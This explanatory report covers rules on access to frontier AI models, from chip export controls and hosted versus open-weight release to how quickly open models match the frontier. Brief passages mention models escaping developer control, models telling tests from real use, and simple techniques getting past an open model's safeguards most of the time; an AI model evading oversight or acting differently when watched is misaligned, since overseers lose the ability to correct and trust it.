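# Rules and incentives for who can develop and deploy powerful AI

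## What are access rules and incentives for AI?

Access rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are rules that states and companies set on who may obtain the means to build an AI model, obtain the model itself, or use it. Incentives influence the same decisions less directly, by changing what a developer gains or loses from each choice while leaving it free to choose. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in 2026 it began restricting access to particular finished models. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist at the time.

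A model of this kind is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines weights as parameters representing the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. During training, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute (chips and time on them) can run a copy of the model. The product people use also has parts outside the weights, such as a chat window and filters that block certain requests, and someone who has the weights can run the model without those filters.

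A developer can let outsiders use its model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers. Users send requests and get answers back, and the provider can monitor their use and cut them off. With open weights, anyone can download the model file. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline, so outsiders can run and alter the model but not rebuild it.

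### Who, what and how

"Open" and "closed" are crude descriptions of access to AI models. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits access into who gets it, to which parts of the model, and in what way. Those with access might be a company's own staff, a government testing institute, outside auditors, researchers or the general public. The parts include the weights, code, training data and outputs. Some users can only ask questions and read answers, while others can inspect and change the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how a model behaves, falls between these two levels of access. A provider can offer fine-tuning on its own computers without handing over the weights.

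A single model can therefore be open to one group and nearly closed to another. Kembery and Reed (2024) call the whole pattern an access regime in a companion paper, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*. In their example, a government safety institute gets the weights, trusted researchers get fine-tuning and the public gets a chat window. They also drew a grid for companies to fill in, with groups of users down the side and ways of using the model across the top. In each square, the company judges whether that combination is safe. The values in their sample grid are hypothetical, which reflected the state of the field in 2024. By their account, companies made these decisions ad hoc and with little data on how much risk each kind of access adds. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has since worked with 39 experts on a similar matrix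 for one group, the outside evaluators who test frontier models.

The parts are less separate than they look in a grid. Kembery and colleagues warn that a user with access to one component can sometimes extract information about another. Companies worry most about distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them, without access to the weights. The scheme also starts with a finished model, but some of the strongest access rules apply earlier, to the chips, where the same three questions still work.

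### One model, five stages

A company building a frontier model first needs many specialised chips, which it can buy or rent. Chip makers and cloud companies choose their customers, but governments usually have the final say through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it was meant to stop companies from getting round limits on shipments by renting the same computing power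 in a third country.

Governments can reverse a chip rule more easily than they can take back a delivered chip. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the same bureau had loosened its policy on selling certain chips to China, from presuming that it would refuse a licence to judging each case. Governments can still restrict how delivered chips are used. The November rule gives data centres that already serve the listed companies 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

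At the next stage, training, a state could require developers to get permission before starting a large run, and refuse those who fail to meet safety standards. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarise a 2023 white paper that considered licences for deploying frontier models and, more tentatively, for developing them. They expected a frontier model to cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so a rule at this stage would affect only a handful of rich companies. Some of the white paper's co-authors worked at such companies, and the summary tells readers to be suspicious for that reason. If a state refuses or halts a run, it can reverse that decision later, though time and money will have been lost. Once the run has finished, the weights exist, and any further rule has to govern what people do with them.

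The developer's own staff normally use a model before anyone else. The company decides which employees may use it and for what work, but a state can intervene. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of the AI company Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. A company can withdraw internal access within hours, provided that nobody has copied the weights. Anderljung and colleagues expected attempts to steal weights to become more sophisticated as models became more valuable. By 2024, according to Kembery and colleagues, research on access had concentrated on the public and neglected people inside the companies.

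The fourth stage is hosted use by outsiders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a good example, since the two models are the same underneath. Everyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems screened the requests, and a weaker model handled those touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers access with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones kept. Nobody outside the company received the weights. In the terms of the 2024 framework, the part of the model on offer stayed the same, while the users and their permissions varied.

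Hosted access is also the easiest kind to take back. The launch was on 9 June, and the government's order arrived on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. On 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access was back. When a provider withdraws a model, users keep the answers they have already collected, including any that a rival gathered for distillation.

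Last, the company may publish the weights. Unless a law forbids it, the company alone makes that decision. It can wait and publish later, but as Tse and colleagues observe, nobody can close a model once it is open. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can bypass the built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning. The developer also can no longer see who runs the model or for what purpose. The largest open-weight models take substantial compute and skill to run and alter, so Tse and colleagues think well-resourced actors pose most of the misuse risk at the frontier. No provider can screen these actors or cut off their access.

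### Kinds of rule and who makes them

A prohibition forbids something outright, as a law against publishing the weights of any model that can help design a biological weapon would. A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful, as with the chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies. A condition of use is a term people must accept to get access. To use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, they had to let Anthropic keep records of all traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. An incentive gives people a reason to act a certain way but leaves the choice to them. If courts made developers pay for the harm their models cause, a developer could still release a risky model but would have a financial reason to test it first. Anderljung and colleagues left open how far such liability could complement regulation, or in places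 replace it.

A licence requirement can be almost a ban in practice, depending on how officials handle applications. Under a presumption of denial, most applicants can expect to be refused. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the June order on Anthropic's models as legally a licence requirement, though its immediate effect was that nobody outside the company could use them.

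Companies write most of the rules that users encounter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these measures remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some into law. A company knows its own model best and can change a safeguard quickly, but it can also drop one just as quickly. Kembery and Reed point out that wider access may bring in paying customers even where it also helps malicious users.

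States can regulate every company in their territory and, through export controls, many outside it. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported in July that both the United States and China now want a say in when frontier models are released and who may use them. State rules are not always public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the American arrangement as a de facto licensing system under a framework that the government had not published by mid-October.

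International agreements are the least developed kind of access rule, although the case for them is easy to make. Model weights published in one country become available in all the others, so a government's restrictions can fail if another government allows publication. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues found no international consensus on access. They recommended that international bodies begin with discussions, and put commitments between states at least three years away.

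### Four aims that conflict

People want access rules to do at least four things: prevent misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers; prevent loss of control, in which AI systems end up operating outside anyone's control; let the benefits of AI spread widely; and keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies or governments. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts all four goals, but they disagree about the rules because a rule that serves one goal often harms another.

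Withholding weights is the plainest case. It helps against misuse by keeping a dangerous capability behind a provider who can monitor use and refuse requests, but it also denies many harmless people the benefits of open models. An article in Just Security, an online law and security journal, argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to build a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones, so they will build on open models. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let people adapt a model to languages and professions that large providers neglect, and run it on site where sensitive data must not leave.

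The public loses less when only selected users get full access, since most people can still use most of the model's capabilities. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected users very unevenly. The safeguards diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist without special access got the weaker model for much of an ordinary day's work. Someone also has to choose who gets full access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that treating access as a matter of national security leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little influence over the consequences. A rule against misuse can therefore increase the concentration of power that other rules try to prevent.

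Loss of control doesn't fit these trade-offs well. A model could escape its developer's control during internal use, before any outsider has access, and limits on customers would not prevent that. Some research on keeping models under control also needs direct access to the weights, so a rule that restricts access can slow work that would make later models safer. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because, they argue, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. The framework's co-developer, the Chinese company Z.AI, has an interest in that position because it releases open models. The position also relies on an absence of evidence, and no provider can switch off a downloaded copy that misbehaves.

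Access restrictions do the most good before a capability has spread, because afterwards the people they exclude can get it elsewhere. But the danger is also least understood in that early period. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Testing before release is of limited help. Anderljung and colleagues note that new abilities appear unpredictably and that people keep discovering them after release, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A provider that hosts its model can correct a mistake within hours, but published weights cannot be taken back. How long a developer or government can usefully delay publication depends on how soon someone else reaches the same capability.

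## How fast do AI capabilities spread?

By most measurements from 2026, anyone can download a model about as capable as the best hosted models of three to eight months earlier. Researchers use the term "diffusion" for this spread of a capability from its first developer to others. An access rule delays only people who don't yet have a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them a capability comparable to the restricted one. People differ a great deal in how quickly they can get a substitute.

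### Six routes to the same capability

The most obvious route is independent development, in which another company trains its own model. It needs chips, data and skilled staff, but unlike the pioneer, it knows from the start that the capability is possible. Published research and staff hired from the pioneer often give it a rough idea of the method. A second route is cheaper training, which lets companies develop the capability even if they could not have afforded to go first.

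Distillation, or training a model to imitate another model's answers, saves a developer much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The developer still needs a competent model to start from and compute for the training. Distillation can copy only what the other model's provider makes available, which is why Fable 5's safeguards covered it.

American and Chinese companies disagree about how much Chinese models owe to distillation. On the Chinese news site ifeng, 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that the developer Moonshot credits the gains of its Kimi K3 model to original architecture, and that the next version, K3.1 Pro, improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That improvement doesn't rule out distillation. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro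 flirts with open weights leadership*, so it would have kept anything K3 had learned from other models' answers. The new defences may also have let some copying through.

Theft or a leak gives someone else a model's weights, so they don't have to train it. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, someone posted a copy online. Whoever gets a model this way doesn't get later improvements and still needs the compute to run it. Getting access through an intermediary takes less effort. A customer whom the provider would turn away can buy use of the model from a reseller or through another company's account, but the provider can cut off that access once it finds out.

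A competitor's open release makes a capability available to everyone at once. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The Chinese company Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. The weights then became public. By late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, about five months after its announcement. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model and benefits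 from that conclusion.

A group that could acquire a capability by any of several routes can expect to get it sooner than it would by any one route alone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives each route a constant rate of success and adds the rates together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group would wait on average two years to develop a capability itself, four years to steal it and eight months for a rival to publish it. The yearly rates are 0.5, 0.25 and 1.5, which sum to 2.25, so the expected wait is about five months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait only to six months, while preventing publication would lengthen it to 16 months. Adding the rates assumes that the routes are independent, and they often aren't, since a thief can publish what he steals and one new training method can help every laboratory at once.

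### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls over time, because chips deliver more computation per dollar and developers find methods that need less of it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that this lets more actors afford a given capability (the access effect) and gives each actor a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Because of the performance effect, the developers who spend most tend to reach new capabilities first.

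If a model costs $100 million to train and the cost falls threefold each year (an illustrative rate), the same capability costs about $11 million after two years and about $1.2 million after four. A company with $11 million to spend can therefore match the original model after two years. But a leader that still spends $100 million then has a model that would have cost $900 million at the start, so the smaller company is still two years behind. In general, if costs fall by a factor *r* each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget trails by log *k* / log *r* years. At the illustrative rate, a developer with a third of the leader's budget trails by one year.

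*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) provides the best long-run estimate of the real rate. Using language models from 2012 to 2023, it estimated that the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.8-fold each year, halving about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Over four years, that range would reduce the cost of the $100 million model to between about $130,000 and $9 million. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further. The data stop in 2023, and developers have changed their training methods a good deal since, so the current rate could be far from the central estimate.

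Falling costs alone can't explain how closely followers now trail the leaders. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes open labs as having far smaller budgets than the leaders. If costs fall threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about two years behind, yet the measured gaps are only months. Borrowed ideas and distillation could explain some of the difference, and so could the fact that large companies don't put their whole budget into one model.

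Pilz and colleagues conclude from the performance effect that the biggest spenders will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, so it matters most that they test for it and share what they find. This gives governments some time to prepare before the capability spreads.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the most detailed figures on hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the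 best closed models of February.

The upper figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step. One range imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. They also lack the active defenders of a real network. When a model stalls, it's unclear from the results whether it has too little hacking skill or too little ability to sustain a long plan.

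Other 2026 measurements cover different models and skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), an AI researcher's analysis, uses a general index of benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI has published a cyber estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and a general one in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated the overall lag of one Chinese model, as reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (Digital Watch). AISI returned to the question in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

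| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April test, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading US models, all abilities combined | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January with the closed frontier, general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models, hacking tasks and ranges | 4–7 months |
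| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with publicly available closed models, general index | 93 days (64 when its weights came out) |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, three new cyber ranges | Nearly 5 months, from Mythos 5's launch to Kimi's weights |

The estimates of three and seven months differ largely because they measure different abilities. Raschka's three months is for general ability, while the longer estimates from AISI and Epoch AI are for hacking. The same model can be further behind on one than on the other. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the general index at its release, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking.

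Developers may cause part of that difference on purpose. Moonshot says it reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if closed providers block most hacking requests, because a developer training on their models' answers would then have few good examples to learn from. GLM-5.2, though, was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. CAISI judged it similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 in hacking.

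The measured lag also depends on the dates used. Raschka counts from the first day a public closed model reached the open model's score. By this count, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when its weights came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the matching closed model had changed. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the count starts after the capability first existed.

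Public benchmarks can understate how far followers lag, because followers may tune their models to the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. A lag of three months on a general index should therefore count as the low end of the plausible range.

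It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. By AISI's figures, the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, and AISI reported in December that it had broadly held since. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four the following May. Raschka's release-day lags rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, then fell to 64 for K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026, so users who can't or won't run a Chinese model face a longer wait.

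### Having a model and being able to use it

A benchmark lag measures how long it takes for a comparable model to appear, but a given person may need much longer to use it. Hardware is the first obstacle. K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill three terabytes, nearly a hundred times the memory of a 32-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Smaller models catch up later, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those small enough for consumer cards matched the frontier within a year. People can also pay a company to run an open model for them. This removes the hardware problem, but as with a closed model, the provider could monitor their use and refuse requests.

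Once a model is running, each attempt is fairly cheap. AISI estimated that one cyber-range run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. Performance also differed, and V4-Pro fell behind even a cheaper closed model on the corporate network. It is fairer to compare costs only on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

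The skill and preparation needed for an AI-driven cyberattack can cost far more than running it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six versions of Firefox, working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, but the team had already spent more than $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment. Similar spending on Google Chrome produced no working attack. An attacker who copies a proven set-up can skip much of the preparation, so later users may spend far less than the first.

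Attackers and defenders then have to fit the capability into a whole operation. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the Firefox attack works only if the attacker also sets up a website and gets victims to visit it. Defenders also have to check a suspected flaw, write the fix and get users to install it. Commey therefore defines a model as a substitute only with respect to a particular task. A model that finds flaws as well as the restricted one may still not be able to replace it for repairing them or for running an intrusion from start to finish.

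### Is restriction futile?

Some observers think withholding a model is pointless if others will soon match it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that governments could no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to benign users. Events since then support this forecast. Anthropic never offered Mythos 5 to the general public, yet within five months anyone could download a model that matched it on AISI's three new ranges. The July tests did not show whether open models would repeat the frontier's large jump of that spring, but K3.1 Pro's results largely confirmed that they would.

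The delay may still have been useful, despite the forecast. By Anthropic's count, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became public. That count overstates the protection gained, because the flaws still need fixing after they are found, but the defenders had months to work. If a few months are enough to fix the most dangerous flaws, a restriction can succeed even though it is certain to lapse.

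Lambert questions whether the delay prevented much harm. He saw little public evidence of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos itself leaked as an open model in April. By late October, after a run of serious vulnerabilities, he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". The weak part of his argument is using what happened after September to judge what would have happened after April. Defenders had already been at work for five months when GLM-5.3 came out, and a leak in April would have given them no such head start. A month is also a short time to look for harm, given how much preparation the Firefox attacks took.

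Whether a restriction is futile also depends on whom it is meant to stop. Commey assumes, without measuring, that sophisticated attackers would take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After one year of restriction, 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Almost no opportunistic attackers would have one, because they can neither steal weights nor train a model. Under these assumptions, restriction mostly stops opportunistic attackers, and it hinders defenders more than it hinders a capable state.

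In practice, opportunists can use a comparable open-weight model once a competitor publishes one. Withholding a model therefore delays them for at most about as long as open-weight models lag behind it, not counting the time they need to learn to use the substitute. A well-funded intelligence agency may wait much less. A developer can make its own model harder to distill, resell or steal, but it can't stop a rival from training a comparable model and giving it away. Slowing that rival requires the rival's consent, a law in the rival's country, or limits on the chips the rival trains with.

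## Can control of chips and cloud computing limit who develops AI?

Chinese AI developers are short of computing power because of US chip controls, but they still release models only a few months behind the frontier. The controls have never been fully tested, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy.

### Why governments control chips

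A government that wants to decide who trains a frontier model could try to control data, methods, skilled staff or computing power. Data and methods cost almost nothing to copy, and staff can change employers. Computing power is easier to control because it depends on chips, which are physical objects that officials can count at a border and nobody can copy like a file. A cluster large enough to train a frontier model also needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide.

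The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A rule that binds these companies affects almost everyone who buys from them. A June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives describes an advantage that the United States and its allies hold in advanced chips and the equipment and software for making them.

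Many of these chips never enter the United States. US export controls still apply to them under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain US technology.

### How an export licence works

An exporter first checks whether a chip is powerful enough to need a licence. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The exporter then checks where the chip is going, who will receive it and how they will use it, since the licence requirement can depend on any of these.

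Export controls can restrict shipments to a whole country (destination controls), to particular companies wherever they operate (end-user controls), or for particular activities, such as running a data centre for Chinese customers (end-use controls). As an end-user control, the United States has since November 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers these companies' subsidiaries in third countries, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

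An exporter that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If officials presume denial, the applicant has to show why its case is an exception. If officials review applications case by case, they weigh the particular buyer, chip and safeguards.

### US policy from 2022 to 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them a year later. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious version. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of certain advanced closed models.

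The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries by risk. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations, describes an exception for low-risk destinations that required the recipient to certify only once that it met the conditions. Very large orders from riskier buyers would have faced a presumption of denial. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to let places that accepted security conditions access the best American models and the large clusters needed to train them.

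Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said it would not enforce the rule, so no one knows from experience whether a worldwide licensing system would have worked.

The retreat also caused confusion about the older rules. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced chips without licences, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that the 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents had applied throughout.

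By then direct sales to China had become easier. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an independent American laboratory, and checks on customers and remote users. Other exports to China often still face a presumption of denial.

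Renting remained the large gap in export controls. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to receive the same chips itself.

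In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to the remote use of chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* gives the vote as 369 to 22. The Act was still not law in early December.

### What the November rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap in controls on rented chips without new legislation from Congress. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre serving Chinese or other companies that the 2023 control covers must get a licence, but the rule doesn't treat every rental as an export. Officials review applications case by case.

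The requirement applies only if the data centre provides those companies with more than 12 million TPP. A chip at January's limit has a TPP of 21,000, so the threshold equals about 570 such chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. According to PolicyRisk, the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for low-risk countries required reports on certain large orders once they reached 253 million TPP, about 21 times that threshold.

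Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so spreading chips over several buildings isn't enough to avoid the threshold. Changing how the chips are used can also require a licence, for example if an operator buys them for European customers and later switches to Chinese ones. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

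The 90-day grace period for data centres that already served such customers ends on 17 February 2027, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the research firm of that name. BIS threatens future export restrictions against data centres that continue without a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims that earlier rentals were or weren't legal contestable, which matters to operators who relied on the old opinions.

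A separate part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

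Companies could get around the rule in several ways. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS thinks they don't pose the same threat. But the same chips can train a general-purpose model, so a provider relying on this exemption needs to know what its customer is doing as well as who it is. A Chinese company could also try to rent amounts below the threshold from several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training, because the chips constantly exchange results, but much easier for running a finished model for many separate users.

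Another gap is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, so it restricts the means of making a model but not the transfer of a finished one.

### What Congress may add

Congress is considering stricter limits on chip exports to China in the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It contains the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The bill was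 due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, and both chambers had yet to hold final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on course to pass the controls within days.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A statutory ban would be harder for an administration to loosen than a licensing policy, which BIS changed on its own in January. The Chip Security Act covers the tracking of exported chips, and the Match Act covers chipmaking machines. The Remote Access Security Act is not among these three bills, so restrictions on renting chips would still rest on the November rule.

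### Evidence that the controls work

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, gives some idea of how scarce advanced chips are in the country. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares only two sites and excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have at home or rent abroad, so it doesn't measure China's total computing power against America's.

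Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of rented Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that this was mostly a system the US government had chosen. BIS's earlier opinions broadly support that claim about renting, so the success of Chinese models before November 2026 is weak evidence that chip controls can't work.

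According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, thinks the gap between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips. This forecast assumes a complete loss, but the November rule allows some access to continue under licence or below the threshold.

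If Moonshot did slow down, people waiting for its open weights would wait longer. With the same invented yearly rates as before, 1.5 for a rival's open release and 0.75 for all other routes, Commey's method gives an average wait of about five months. If a chip shortage halved the rate for a rival's open release, the average wait would rise to eight months. Chip controls can therefore keep a restriction on a model useful for longer.

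Smuggling weakens controls on chips. Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total ended up in China. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping there. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

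This trade category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But the average price of the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments was $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests that many were AI servers. The statistics make large-scale diversion likely, though they aren't enough to confirm the 1.5-gigawatt total. Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but they give no figures. Some of those re-exports could be lawful, because the US government has allowed case-by-case sales of H200-class chips since January.

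Black-market prices suggest that smuggling doesn't meet demand. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reported in November that the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. US officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

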